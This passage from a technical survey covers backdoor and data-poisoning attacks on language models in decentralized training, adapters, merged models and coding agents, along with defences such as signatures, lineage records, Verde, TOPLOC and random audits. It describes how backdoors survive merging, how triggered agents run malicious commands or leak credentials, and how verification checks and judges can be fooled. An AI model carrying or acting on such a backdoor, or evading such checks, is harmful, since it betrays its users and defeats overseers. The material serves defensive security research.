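The attackers in these experiments did not change their answers to get past either defense. They could have added text to persuade the judge to approve the answers, much as people write prompts to get around a chatbot's safety rules. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and leave it for later work. The judge's detection rates of 91.7% and 95.2% were therefore measured against attackers who were not trying to fool it, and attackers who tried would probably get more answers through.

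They also suggest that an attacker could use *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that appears unrelated to them. A judge would then find nothing wrong with the poisoned answers. They call such an attack virtually impossible to defend against. That seems too strong when participants share one model, because exact regeneration would reject text from any other model, however innocent it looked. The claim is more plausible when participants use different models. Nobody seems to have tested this attack in shared reinforcement learning yet.

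The evidence on larger models is thin. Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks on models with 3 billion weights, and success rates still passed 50% within 20 rounds. Most attacks took longer to work, which fits the calculation that better honest answers leave the attacker less influence. The library attack was less successful, perhaps because the larger models quickly corrected the behavior. The attack on answer length was considerably more successful. In the version they published in July 2026, Blagoev and colleagues claim that the defenses stop every attack except excessive length.

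*Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a related attack that poisons the training questions instead of the answers. Using 200 poisoned examples, regardless of the size of the dataset, the attack gave a model a backdoor that bypasses its safety training and barely affected how well the model learned its task. Souly and colleagues similarly found that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share. The attack could be a problem for runs whose contributors bring their own questions, because an honest model's answers to a poisoned question will pass any check on whether the right model wrote them.

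### Systems in use

Grail, a system from the Templar project behind Covenant-72B, pays contributors for this work. Blagoev and colleagues knew of no running system that did. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a deployment in which anonymous contributors wrote answers for two models of 7 billion weights, one for mathematics and one for programming. A single central machine did all the training. Accuracy on new questions rose by about 50 percentage points in both subjects, so anonymous contributors can supply useful answers. The deployment did not include a poisoning test.

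Contributors to grail must send validators a fingerprint of the model's internal numbers with each answer. Templar Research's *grail-v0* presents this fingerprint as proof that the current version of the model generated the answer. The fingerprint alone may not prove that, because the model also computes internal numbers for text that a person wrote and fed into it. An attacker could therefore write a poisoned answer by hand and obtain a matching fingerprint. Validators would also need something like the probability check, which missed most of the false arithmetic in the simulations.

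Templar Research also notes that the payments encourage contributors to produce answers quickly, and that some seem to use several chips or machines at once. If the trainer uses more answers from faster contributors, one well-equipped attacker could supply much more than a quarter of the answers, which was the simulated attacker's share.

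## Poisoned adapters, merged models and re-uploaded weights

In the runs described so far, contributors worked on a shared model under common rules. Much of the work on open models is less organized. Someone downloads a finished model, trains it a little further and uploads the result to a *model hub*, a website such as Hugging Face where anyone can publish weights. Someone else then downloads that version and changes it again. Nobody assigns or scores the work, and the contributors may not know about one another.

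Few of them can afford to retrain every weight, so many train an *adapter*, a small set of added numbers. LoRA, the type in the FedGraph and Safe-FedLLM experiments, leaves each grid of original weights $W$ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner grids:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with 8 columns in $B$ and 8 rows in $A$ contains 65,536, or one for every 256 in $W$. A contributor can upload the adapter as a separate file, or add $BA$ to $W$ and upload the complete model. Once they are added, nobody can separate $BA$ from $W$ without a copy of the original weights.

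People also *merge* models, which means combining the weights of several models without further training. If $\theta_0$ is a base model and $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ are versions that different people fine-tuned from it, a simple merge is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i (\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

With $n$ models and every $\lambda_i$ set to $1/n$, this is a plain average. The arithmetic is close to that of a SparseLoCo round, but a merge has no validator, and whoever does it picks the models and the values of $\lambda$.

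### Three uploads, one backdoor

Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Chloe, build on the same base model in turn, and Ana's training data contains poison.

| | What they do | What they publish | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Trains an adapter on customer-service conversations and adds it to the base model | The complete weights and the name of the base model | The conversations, including the poisoned ones |
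| Ben | Merges Ana's model with one for programming | The merged weights and the names of both parents | The exact version of each parent and the values of $\lambda$ |
| Chloe | Fine-tunes Ben's model on her company's documents and rounds the weights to 4 bits | A smaller file under a new product name | Ana's and Ben's names |

Ana could be an attacker, or she could have downloaded a poisoned dataset in good faith. Either way, someone who uses Chloe's model has no reason to suspect Ana, or even to know that she exists.

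The lost conversations matter most if the backdoor is ever triggered. CodeTracer, a tool from the University of Louisville and the University of North Texas, starts from a piece of insecure code that a model wrote and searches the fine-tuning data for the examples that taught the model to write it. According to Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026), it missed fewer than 3% of the poisoned examples hidden among more than a million files, at about a third of a dollar per case. But CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning data. Chloe could run it on her own documents and find nothing, because the poison was in Ana's. Ana may no longer have her data. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an attacker can also delete the poisoned samples after training.

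Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) compares this kind of inheritance to a compiler that Ken Thompson described in 1984. A compiler turns source code into a working program, and Thompson's secretly put a backdoor into every program it compiled, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code of those programs would not have revealed it. The comparison fits the missing records well, but it overstates how reliably a backdoor spreads between models, because fine-tuning and merging change the weights that contain the backdoor, while Thompson's compiler copied its backdoor exactly.

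### Does the backdoor survive?

Merging an adapter into its own base model should not weaken a backdoor, because $W + BA$ gives the same results as the base model with the adapter attached, apart from rounding. The security company ProjectDiscovery merged a poisoned adapter into the base weights for a test in October 2026, *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, and the backdoor still worked.

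Further fine-tuning is less predictable. It nearly removed Zhu and colleagues' advertising backdoor but hardly affected the one that Hu and colleagues planted, perhaps because they planted it much earlier and with far more text. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents*, a secondhand summary of the 250-document study, reports that 50 to 100 good examples made a backdoor much weaker and 2,000 practically removed it. But those examples taught the model to ignore the trigger, so whoever wrote them had to know the trigger, which Chloe would not.

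Merging with unrelated models tends to weaken a backdoor. Similarly, in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' work, honest updates canceled most of the attack's effect when the attackers did not magnify their own updates. Suppose that when the trigger appears, the base model's raw score is 5 points higher for a safe reply than for the attacker's command. Ana's poisoned training raises the command's score by 12 points, which puts it 7 points ahead. If the other models don't change these scores and the 12-point gain shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$, the command's lead after merging is $m = 12\lambda - 5$. With only two possible replies, the model outputs the command with probability $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

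| Models in an equal merge | Command's lead | Chance of the command | Chance if the poison adds 24 points instead of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no merge) | 7 | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 95% |
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 73% |

Real models respond to weight changes much less regularly than this. Still, the example shows why an attacker who expects a merge would make the backdoor stronger than it would otherwise need to be, and why a weakened backdoor can still be dangerous in an agent. If each request containing the trigger has a 12% chance of producing the command, there is a 92% chance that the command appears at least once in 20 independent requests.

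In *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024), Arora, He and colleagues proposed merging as a defense and found that combining a backdoored language model with similar models reduced attack success by about 75% on average. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studied attacks on merged image classifiers. Merging weakened existing backdoors, so Zhang and colleagues trained theirs to work across a range of merging coefficients $\lambda$, and a single poisoned model was then enough to compromise the merged one. Image classifiers are very different from coding agents, but the result is a good reason not to rely on merging as a defense against an attacker who has planned for it.

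Merging also gives little protection when the models descend from the same poisoned model. If Ben's programming model also descends from Ana's, both parents contain the backdoor, and averaging them keeps it at close to full strength. Ben could avoid this by choosing parents with separate histories, but he would need accurate records to identify them.

### Malicious code and learned behavior

A downloaded model can also contain ordinary malware. Many older model files use *pickle*, a Python format for saving data that can include executable code, so opening one may be enough to infect the machine even if the weights are harmless. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, or less than 0.04%.

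File scanners look for suspicious instructions of this kind, and a safer format can exclude them. Hugging Face developed one called *safetensors*, which stores a short description of the weights followed by the numbers, and loading them runs no code from the file. The rest of the download still needs checking because some models come with their own Python programs. The download may also include a template that formats the conversation before the model reads it, and an attacker could use this template to insert hidden instructions.

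None of this helps against a backdoor in the weights, because poisoned weights are valid numbers. In ProjectDiscovery's test, as in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the model had learned to write a command that fetched a malicious program from a web address, and the agent ran the command. The program itself was not in the model file. Finding such behavior takes a different type of tool, such as the backdoor scanner in Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

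### Cheap demonstrations on coding agents

Several security teams showed in 2026 that training a backdoor into a model can cost very little. In July, Digital Trends described an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the code-security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned an open model to switch JavaScript coding conventions even when the user had told it not to. She then used ten poisoned examples to make it write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100.

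Digital Trends reports that the model produced the vulnerable code "reliably" and that larger models were easier to compromise, but it does not name the models or give a success rate. Semgrep's July article makes the broader case for auditing models and does not describe the experiment. The ten examples suggest that fine-tuning attacks can be very small, but there is too little detail to compare them with other results.

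ProjectDiscovery poisoned Qwen2.5 models so that a chosen phrase would make them download and run a program. When 15 of 1,500 examples were poisoned, a model with 1.5 billion weights produced the malicious command in 75% to 98% of tests that included the phrase, depending on the training run. The model still chose the right tool 99% to 100% of the time on normal requests.

The company then moved to a model with about 7.6 billion weights and connected it to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The backdoor worked in all 50 tests with the trigger, and the model behaved correctly in all 50 tests without it. A result of 50 out of 50 is consistent with a true success rate of about 94% or higher. In the full demonstration, the agent sent a project's credentials to a server the company controlled. The total cost was less than $50.

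This version used 125 poisoned examples out of 625. ProjectDiscovery attributes the increase to a harder task, because the agent had eleven tools instead of two and much longer instructions. It also sees the small absolute number as support for Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs hardly depends on model size. That inference is weak because the number rose about eightfold and the task changed along with the model.

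AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor with a more natural trigger, which a developer could set off just by doing ordinary work. Its author, also at a security company, used LoRA to poison five open models with different designs. The models behaved normally on every other task the author tried, but they inserted malicious code every time they were asked to change a file in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

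*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a November paper from Microsoft's security teams, discusses how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. A poisoned checkpoint affects the people who download it or build on it, but a poisoned dataset can reach many more models, because every developer who trains on it may unknowingly create a new backdoored model, as Ana might have done.

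Paxton-Fear, ProjectDiscovery and AISLE poisoned models as experiments, so their results do not show that anyone has done this to real users. Semgrep stated in July that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. That is mildly reassuring at best. People find malware in files because they have good tools for it, but a careful backdoor could remain in use for a long time before anyone noticed.

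### Changing a few neurons

An attacker may not need to train the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports on Lazarus, a Microsoft experiment separate from the work of Minnich and colleagues. The researchers changed fewer than ten *neurons*, units inside the model that each respond to a pattern in the input. They chose neurons that ordinary text rarely activates, then altered them to detect a trigger and make the model write a command. In one demonstration, the trigger was the arrival of the year 2027. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

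To change weights stored inside a company, the attacker needs write access, which would probably take a stolen account or a compromised storage system. The attack is easier on a model hub, because anyone can download an open model, edit the copy and upload it under a similar name.

Microsoft recommends comparing each checkpoint with the base model its publisher declares. Ordinary fine-tuning makes small changes to many weights, while this attack makes large changes to a few. Suppose fine-tuning changes the weights of each of a model's 10,000 neurons by 1%, and an attacker changes those of eight neurons by 300%. The average change rises only from 1% to about 1.24%, but the eight neurons rank at the top when an auditor sorts all the neurons by size of change.

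A backdoor trained into the model would be much harder to find this way. ProjectDiscovery's adapter spread its changes through the weights as any LoRA adapter does, so comparing it with the base model would probably show what looked like normal fine-tuning. The comparison also depends on honest records. If Chloe names only the original base model, the auditor sees her changes mixed with Ana's and Ben's.

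Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the altered neurons when asked to look for them. Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objected that Microsoft gave no detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs, according to ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*. He added that catching experimental changes does not show that the agents would catch an attacker trying to evade detection. This objection is fair and also applies to several of the defenses against poisoned updates.

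### What a signature proves

A published hash lets Ben confirm that he has the same file Ana uploaded, provided he gets the hash from somewhere an attacker could not also have changed. A *digital signature* also gives evidence of who published the file. Ana computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with her matching public key can check the signature. If someone changes even one weight, the check fails.

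A valid signature shows that the holder of Ana's key signed this exact file, but it gives no information about her training data. If her conversations contained poison, she would sign the poisoned model and every check would pass. Checking the signature would still expose a copy falsely attributed to her.

A release under a trusted name may not come from its usual owner. In November 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official agent-framework package on PyPI, the main public index of Python software. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the attacker uploaded the second version after PyPI had quarantined the first. This was an attack on software, not on a model's weights. Keeping the signing key separate from the publishing account would help in such a case, unless the attacker also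 controlled the key and could sign the malicious release.

### Lineage records and bills of materials

Signatures are more useful when they cover how each model was made. A *lineage record* for Ben's model would contain the hashes of both parents, the values of $\lambda$, the version of the merging software and the hash of the result. Anyone with the two parents could then repeat the merge, which takes little compute because it requires no training. If the resulting hash matched the one in the record, it would show that Ben added nothing of his own. Someone could check Chloe's rounding in the same way if she published the unrounded model.

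Ana's fine-tuning is harder to verify, because an auditor would need to obtain her data and repeat the training. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* argues that Semgrep worries too much about being unable to reverse-engineer a model, when the real needs are verified lineage, reproducible training and evidence of tampering. That argument is convincing for Ben's step, but even an exact rerun of Ana's training would only reproduce the backdoor, and someone would still have to find the poison in her conversations.

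An *AI bill of materials* is a list of what went into a model, such as its parent models, datasets and software. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for listing the parts of ordinary software, now also cover models and datasets. These lists are mainly useful after someone discovers a problem. If someone found a backdoor in Ana's model, a hub with complete lists could identify all the models descended from it and warn their users within hours. A list cannot show that its author was truthful or that a listed dataset was clean.

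Current practice falls far short of that. Hugging Face lets uploaders name a model's parents and state whether it is an adapter, a fine-tuned version, a merge or a compressed copy, but it relies on them for accuracy. It shows hashes for large files but does not require publishers to sign their models. NVIDIA announced in 2025 that it was signing the models it publishes in its own catalog. *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026), a Russian news report on Lazarus, describes signatures and provenance checks as work in progress for Foundry, Microsoft's platform for AI models.

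These efforts mostly cover large publishers on platforms they control. There seems to be no reliable count of signed models or complete lineage records on the open hubs, where people like Ana, Ben and Chloe publish. A warning about Ana's model would reach Ben's users if he had listed her model as a parent, but it would not reach Chloe's users, because she named neither Ana nor Ben.

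## Checking that a contributor did the assigned computation

A poisoned update can have a normal size and direction and still lower the loss. A coordinator can check whether the contributor ran the assigned program on the assigned data, instead of judging the update itself. The most direct way is to repeat the work with the same weights, text, settings and random choices, and compare the results.

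In Covenant-72B, repeating one update would have taken another eight-chip server about 20 minutes. Repeating all of them would have required as much hardware as the contributors supplied, and a coordinator with that much would have had little need for contributors. Similarly, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* that a government inspector who repeated every training run would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers combined.

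Checking a computation by repeating it also requires a program with one right answer. Gauntlet lets contributors write their own training code, so it has no single right answer to check against. When a model is split into stages, the checker needs a copy of the stage being checked and everything that passed through it. SENTINEL (Dolatabadi and colleagues) avoids this requirement by comparing signals with a running average.

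### Why honest machines disagree

Repeating a computation faithfully can still give a slightly different result. Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. For example, if a chip keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 in that order gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and adding 100 then gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

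| Order of addition | After one addition | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 | 100.4, rounded to 100 | 100.4, rounded to 100 |
| 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) | 0.8 | 100.8, rounded to 101 |

Real chips keep more digits, but a language model needs billions of additions. A GPU divides each long sum among many small processors working at the same time, and GPUs with different numbers of processors or amounts of memory divide it differently. Even a single GPU may change the order of the additions if the same numbers are arranged differently in its memory. Each training step starts from the weights the previous one produced, so the rounding differences can build up.

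Two honest machines can get slightly different weights because they add numbers in different orders. Comparing hashes therefore doesn't work, since a difference in the last digit of one weight changes the whole hash. The coordinator can either force every machine to add in the same order, which slows the machines down, or accept results that are close enough, which lets an attacker make small changes that pass the check.

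### Verde: repeating one disputed operation

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) enforces a fixed order of floating-point operations. Most of the team works at Gensyn, the company involved in the reinforcement learning experiments. A client gives the same training job to two contributors and accepts the final weights if they match exactly. If they differ, a referee works out who is wrong without repeating the job. The client can act as referee, even on a computer far too small to train the model.

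Suppose two contributors run the same 8,000-step job. Each saves 20 evenly spaced checkpoints and sends the referee their hashes. If the hashes agree at step 3,200 but differ at step 3,600, the error happened somewhere in those 400 steps. Both contributors repeat that stretch, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps, and the referee again finds the first mismatch. They then repeat just those 20 steps, saving a checkpoint after each one. The referee now knows the exact step where they diverged, and each contributor has repeated only 420 steps, about 5% of the job.

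A single step still contains many operations, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. For the disputed step, both contributors list every operation in order, with hashes of its inputs and outputs. Neither can invent a convenient list at this point, because each computed its earlier checkpoint hash from the same list. The referee finds the first entry that differs and settles it in one of three ways:

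- If the contributors disagree about which operation comes next, the referee looks at the client's description of the model.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee checks it against the values that both had already accepted.
- If they agree on the inputs but not on the output, the referee runs that one operation itself, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

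If at least one contributor is honest, the honest result always wins. If both are dishonest and submit the same false result, there is no dispute, and the client accepts it. When one attacker owns 25% of the accounts in a large pool and the client picks two at random, the attacker gets both places about 6% of the time. If the client picks three, the attacker gets all three places about 1.6% of the time. An attacker can raise these odds by registering more accounts, so Verde still needs a separate defense against Sybil attacks.

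Verde also requires honest machines to produce results that match to the last digit. Arun and colleagues therefore wrote *RepOps*, short for "reproducible operators", a library of common operations that always add numbers in the same order. When a GPU multiplies two grids, each entry in the result is a separate sum. With RepOps, the GPU can still compute many entries at once, but it must add the terms within each sum from first to last. The table shows how much this slowed training, and the total overhead when two contributors do the same job.

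| Job | GPU | Extra time with RepOps | Total work, compared with one ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT (66 million weights) | A100, 40 GB | 312% | 8.2 times |
| Training Llama (1 billion) | A100, 40 GB | 67% | 3.3 times |
| Training Llama (1 billion) | T4, 16 GB | 374% | 9.5 times |
| Fine-tuning Llama with LoRA (8 billion) | A100, 80 GB | 126% | 4.5 times |

A project might accept tripling the resources needed for a short, valuable fine-tuning job, but probably not for a whole training run. The version that Arun and colleagues tested also supported only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per contributor, so Covenant-72B's contributors, who needed at least eight GPUs each, could not have used it. Arun and colleagues discuss a rival method that calculates with extra digits and records how it rounded some of the results. It adds only 20% to 40% to the training time, but produces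 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for a model of 1.5 billion weights.

### TOPLOC: checking who generated an answer

In shared reinforcement learning, the coordinator needs to know that contributors generated their answers with the right model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for this that accepts small differences between machines. Most of the team works at Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-2.

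While the contributor's model generates an answer, its last layer computes activations for every token, 4,096 of them in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Every 32 tokens, the contributor saves the 128 largest activations and their positions. It saves the largest because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, which takes 258 bytes. For a 4,000-token answer, the records take about 32 kilobytes, compared with 33 megabytes for the complete activations.

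The validator runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass and compares the largest activations with the recorded ones. A computer stores each number as an *exponent* for its scale and a *mantissa* for its digits. The validator rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas are too far apart on average.

| What the contributor did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
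|---|---|
| Ran the right model on a different GPU or with different software | At most 28 |
| Added a short hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Added a hidden instruction to advertise a supplement | At least 95 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

Ong and colleagues report no false alarms and no missed changes in any setting they tested. The lack of false alarms is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the limits after looking at results from honest machines. But the gap between 28 and 67 is wide, so the check would probably also work well on new examples of these changes.

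The check is also fast. On a 13-billion-weight Llama model, creating the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token and validation took 81 milliseconds. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a run of the same name that used the check. Validators could check answers up to 100 times faster than contributors generated them, and could save more time by checking a random sample of batches that contributors could not predict. Contributors earned rewards for valid batches and penalties for invalid ones.

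As with grail's fingerprints, a matching record shows that the right model processed the answer, but not that the model generated it. For example, Ong and colleagues describe a contributor who generates text with a model that needs less compute, then runs the text through the required model to get the right activations. INTELLECT-2's validators also checked how contributors had picked their tokens and ran basic checks on the data, which should stop some of these answers. However, Blagoev and colleagues' false arithmetic usually passed a check on token probabilities, so such checks may miss poisoned answers.

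Ong and colleagues also expect slight fine-tuning to be much harder to detect than a different model. A contributor might therefore be able to run a copy trained just enough to favor certain answers without being detected.

### From proof-of-learning to proof-of-training-data

For training, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a check that also tolerates rounding differences. The contributor saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps and records which examples it used in between. The verifier repeats only the stretches where the weights changed most, since a faked record is likely to contain sudden jumps. If the recorded weights are $W_{t+k}$ and the repeated training gives $W'_{t+k}$, the verifier accepts the stretch when

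$$d(W_{t+k}, W'_{t+k}) < \delta$$

where $d$ measures distance. The limit $\delta$ has to be larger than normal rounding differences but much smaller than the distance between two separate training runs. Jia and colleagues argued that faking such a record would take at least as much computing as training the model.

Other researchers soon described a fake that takes less computation. The attacker, who already has the final weights, picks a starting point and presents closely spaced points on the straight line between the two as checkpoints. The attacker also alters the training examples so that a real training step hardly moves the weights. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1, the points are 0.02 apart, and the verifier's repeat of the training moves the weights by 0.01. The verifier's result is then at most 0.03 from the next recorded checkpoint, which is less than $\delta$, so the fake passes.

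Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that this attack worked only when the attacker could choose a long interval between checkpoints, which the verifier would normally set. They then developed fakes that worked under a range of settings and required far less computation, some of which exploited the allowance for rounding differences. They also showed that checking only the largest changes lets an attacker choose which stretches of training the verifier checks. All seven designers of the original method were among the co-authors, which makes the criticism more credible. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version that withstands attackers as future work.

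These fakes save the attacker from doing the training. Someone who wants to poison a model may be willing to do the training and lie only about the data. Choi and colleagues designed *proof-of-training-data* to counter this kind of attacker. In their scheme, the trainer hashes every example in the dataset and combines the hashes into a random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example completely changes the order. An attacker therefore can't design examples to push the weights in a chosen direction, because they can't predict what the weights will be when the model trains on those examples.

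The verifier then checks whether each checkpoint reflects the text that the trainer claims to have used. A model usually does slightly better on text it has just seen. Choi and colleagues measure this as

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on passage } d$$

Suppose the average loss on unseen text stays at 3.20. If the loss on a passage is 3.21 before the stretch of training that supposedly contained it and 3.12 afterwards, $\mathcal{M}$ rises from −0.01 to 0.08. Averaged over many passages, the rise is clearest at the checkpoint immediately after the model sees them. Checkpoints faked by taking points on a straight line between two models lack this pattern, so the test catches them. Testing 1% of the text adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, plus the computation needed to repeat any suspicious stretches.

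Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights. Their main difficulty was text the trainer had added secretly, because a verifier cannot test for memorization of a passage it doesn't know about. They could still detect large additions, which made the weights change more than usual. In their smallest such test, the extra text amounted to 5% of one stretch, or about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues contained 420,000 tokens, roughly a sixtieth of that. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

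Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (*PoTS*, 2025) tried to catch backdoors by checking individual training steps as they happen. The auditor repeats the update only for the model's last layers, so checking a step takes about 30% as much computation as training it. In most of the small language models they tested (0.5 to 1.5 billion weights), poisoning 10% of a batch noticeably changed the last layer. In a Llama model, the change was noticeable only when 50% of the batch was poisoned, unless the auditor included a few more layers.

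This is a much larger dose than some attacks need. The auditor must also use the same hardware as the trainer. Seddik and colleagues tested the check on up to four steps, and it became less accurate as it covered more of them. A Covenant-72B update covered 30 steps. To check one with this method, the auditor would have needed the contributor's weights after each step, which would have defeated the purpose of exchanging updates so rarely.

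### Zero-knowledge proofs and secure hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical certificate that a particular program produced a particular result. Anyone can check it without trusting whoever ran the program or seeing the private data involved, and the check needs no allowance for rounding. In principle, a hospital could use one to prove that it had trained a model correctly on patient records without revealing them.

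The obstacle is the amount of computing needed to create a proof, which Arun and colleagues estimate is at least 10,000 times as much as running the program. For a network with 125 million weights, they cite proving times of more than a minute for one pass through the model and about 15 minutes for one training step. At that rate, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would have taken about six months.

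Proofs take even longer for larger models. Ong and colleagues cite 986 seconds to create a proof for a 13-billion-weight Llama model and 803 seconds to check it. They calculate that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 23 days, assuming a separate proof for each token. One proof covering the finished answer might be much faster. These estimates date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer methods may have improved on them. But even with a hundredfold improvement on the estimate by Arun and colleagues, a proof would take 100 times as much computation as the work it verifies.

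*Secure hardware* is much faster. Some chips can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip then uses a secret key that the manufacturer built in to sign a statement identifying the program. The coordinator checks the signature instead of repeating the computation.

But the coordinator has to trust the manufacturer to have designed the chip properly and kept the keys safe. It also has to trust the chip's protection to withstand tampering by the owner, who has physical access to the machine and as much time as they like. Researchers have broken earlier protections of this kind. The signed program must also check its own input, or the contributor could run the right program on the wrong text. These assumptions may be reasonable for known hospitals, but they are harder to accept for anonymous contributors who might gain from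 breaking the chip.

### Checking a tenth of the work

If checking every step costs too much, a coordinator can check some at random. Gorbunov and colleagues make this practical by generating each contributor's batches from a seed that everyone knows, so a checker can recreate the exact batch. If the auditor checks each step with probability $v$ and the attack needs $m$ bad steps, the chance of catching at least one is

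$$1 - (1-v)^m$$

With $v = 10\%$ and 20 bad steps, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. The last column below is for a check that recognizes only 90% of the bad steps it examines.

| Bad steps the attack needs | Chance of catching it with perfect checks | Chance with 90% accurate checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% |
| 5 | 41% | 38% |
| 20 | 88% | 85% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.1% |

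Random checks therefore work well against attacks that need many steps and badly against those that need only one. The calculation also assumes that the auditor chooses each step to check independently. A Covenant-72B contributor sent one update for every 30 steps, so it could have put all 20 bad steps in one round. An auditor who checked 10% of rounds would then have had a 10% chance of catching the attack.

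Even when the auditor catches an attacker, the model may already be poisoned. If the auditor checks 10% of steps, an attacker gets through an average of nine bad steps before the auditor catches one. The coordinator would have to return to a checkpoint from before those steps to be sure of removing their effects.

### Can honest training remove the rest?

In July 2026, Seddik and colleagues proposed a scheme that also uses random audits and relies on honest training to overwrite what the audits miss. At each step, one randomly chosen trainer updates the model and passes it on to the next, rather than several trainers submitting updates to be averaged. A backdoor therefore fades unless the attacker keeps renewing it.

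They describe this as a contest between two processes. An attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps to install the backdoor, which then survives $\pi$ honest steps in a row but not one more. If each step goes to a malicious trainer with probability $p$ and to an honest one with probability $q = 1 - p$, the average number of steps until honest training removes the backdoor is

$$\mu_A = \frac{1 - q^{\pi+1}}{p\,q^{\pi+1}}$$

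With 10% malicious trainers and $\pi = 10$, this comes to about 22 steps. How soon the attacker can reinstall the backdoor depends on how honest steps affect a half-finished attack. With $\tau = 5$, the backdoor is active 69% of the time in the long run if an honest step only delays the attack, but 0.02% of the time if an honest step erases all the attacker's progress. The formulas don't determine which case holds, so honest training could provide little protection or almost complete protection.

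Audits are meant to improve these odds. When an audit catches a malicious update, the coordinator rejects it and applies a 20% cut to that trainer's *weight*, which determines how often it gets picked. As long as attackers keep attacking, their share of the steps and their chance of success shrink towards zero, which is the basis of the proof.

Seddik and colleagues tested the scheme on ResNet-18, a small image classifier, using a backdoor that made it mislabel pictures containing a small patch. They simulated 100 trainers, half of them malicious, over 10,000 steps.

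| Setup | Attack success rate | Accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| One trainer | 99.80% | 79.65% |
| 100 trainers, no audits | 99.52% | 80.09% |
| 100 trainers, 10% of steps audited | 7.20% | 80.06% |

The audits added only 2.8% to the running time. Without them, honest training made almost no difference, so its benefit depends on removing the attackers first. The simulated audits recognized 90% of malicious steps, a rate based on the 2025 method, which had trouble with small amounts of poison.

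The published settings don't obviously lead to a success rate as low as 7.20%. On average, each attacker would take at most about 100 of the 10,000 steps, and the audits would catch about nine of those. Nine cuts of 20% would leave an attacker with 13% of its original weight, so the 50 attackers together would still take about 12% of the steps at the end. Seddik and colleagues estimate that this backdoor takes two malicious steps to install and survives 27 honest ones. With those values, their formulas give a backdoor that is active most of the time. The simulated penalty may have been harsher than the paper describes, or the backdoor may have been easier to remove than they estimated.

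### Backdoors that do not fade

The proof also holds only if honest training removes the backdoor before anyone uses the model. Zhu and colleagues' advertising backdoor faded quickly, but the one Hu and colleagues planted during pretraining hardly faded. The attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* also survived safety training in most cases. In 2025, Seddik and colleagues themselves cited research on backdoors that persist through safety training.

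With 10% malicious trainers, the formula for $\mu_A$ gives an average of about 16 billion steps to remove a backdoor that survives 200 honest steps instead of 10, because a malicious trainer would almost always renew it before it wore off. Excluding the attackers would stop the renewals, but a backdoor that outlasts the rest of the training would still be in the finished model.

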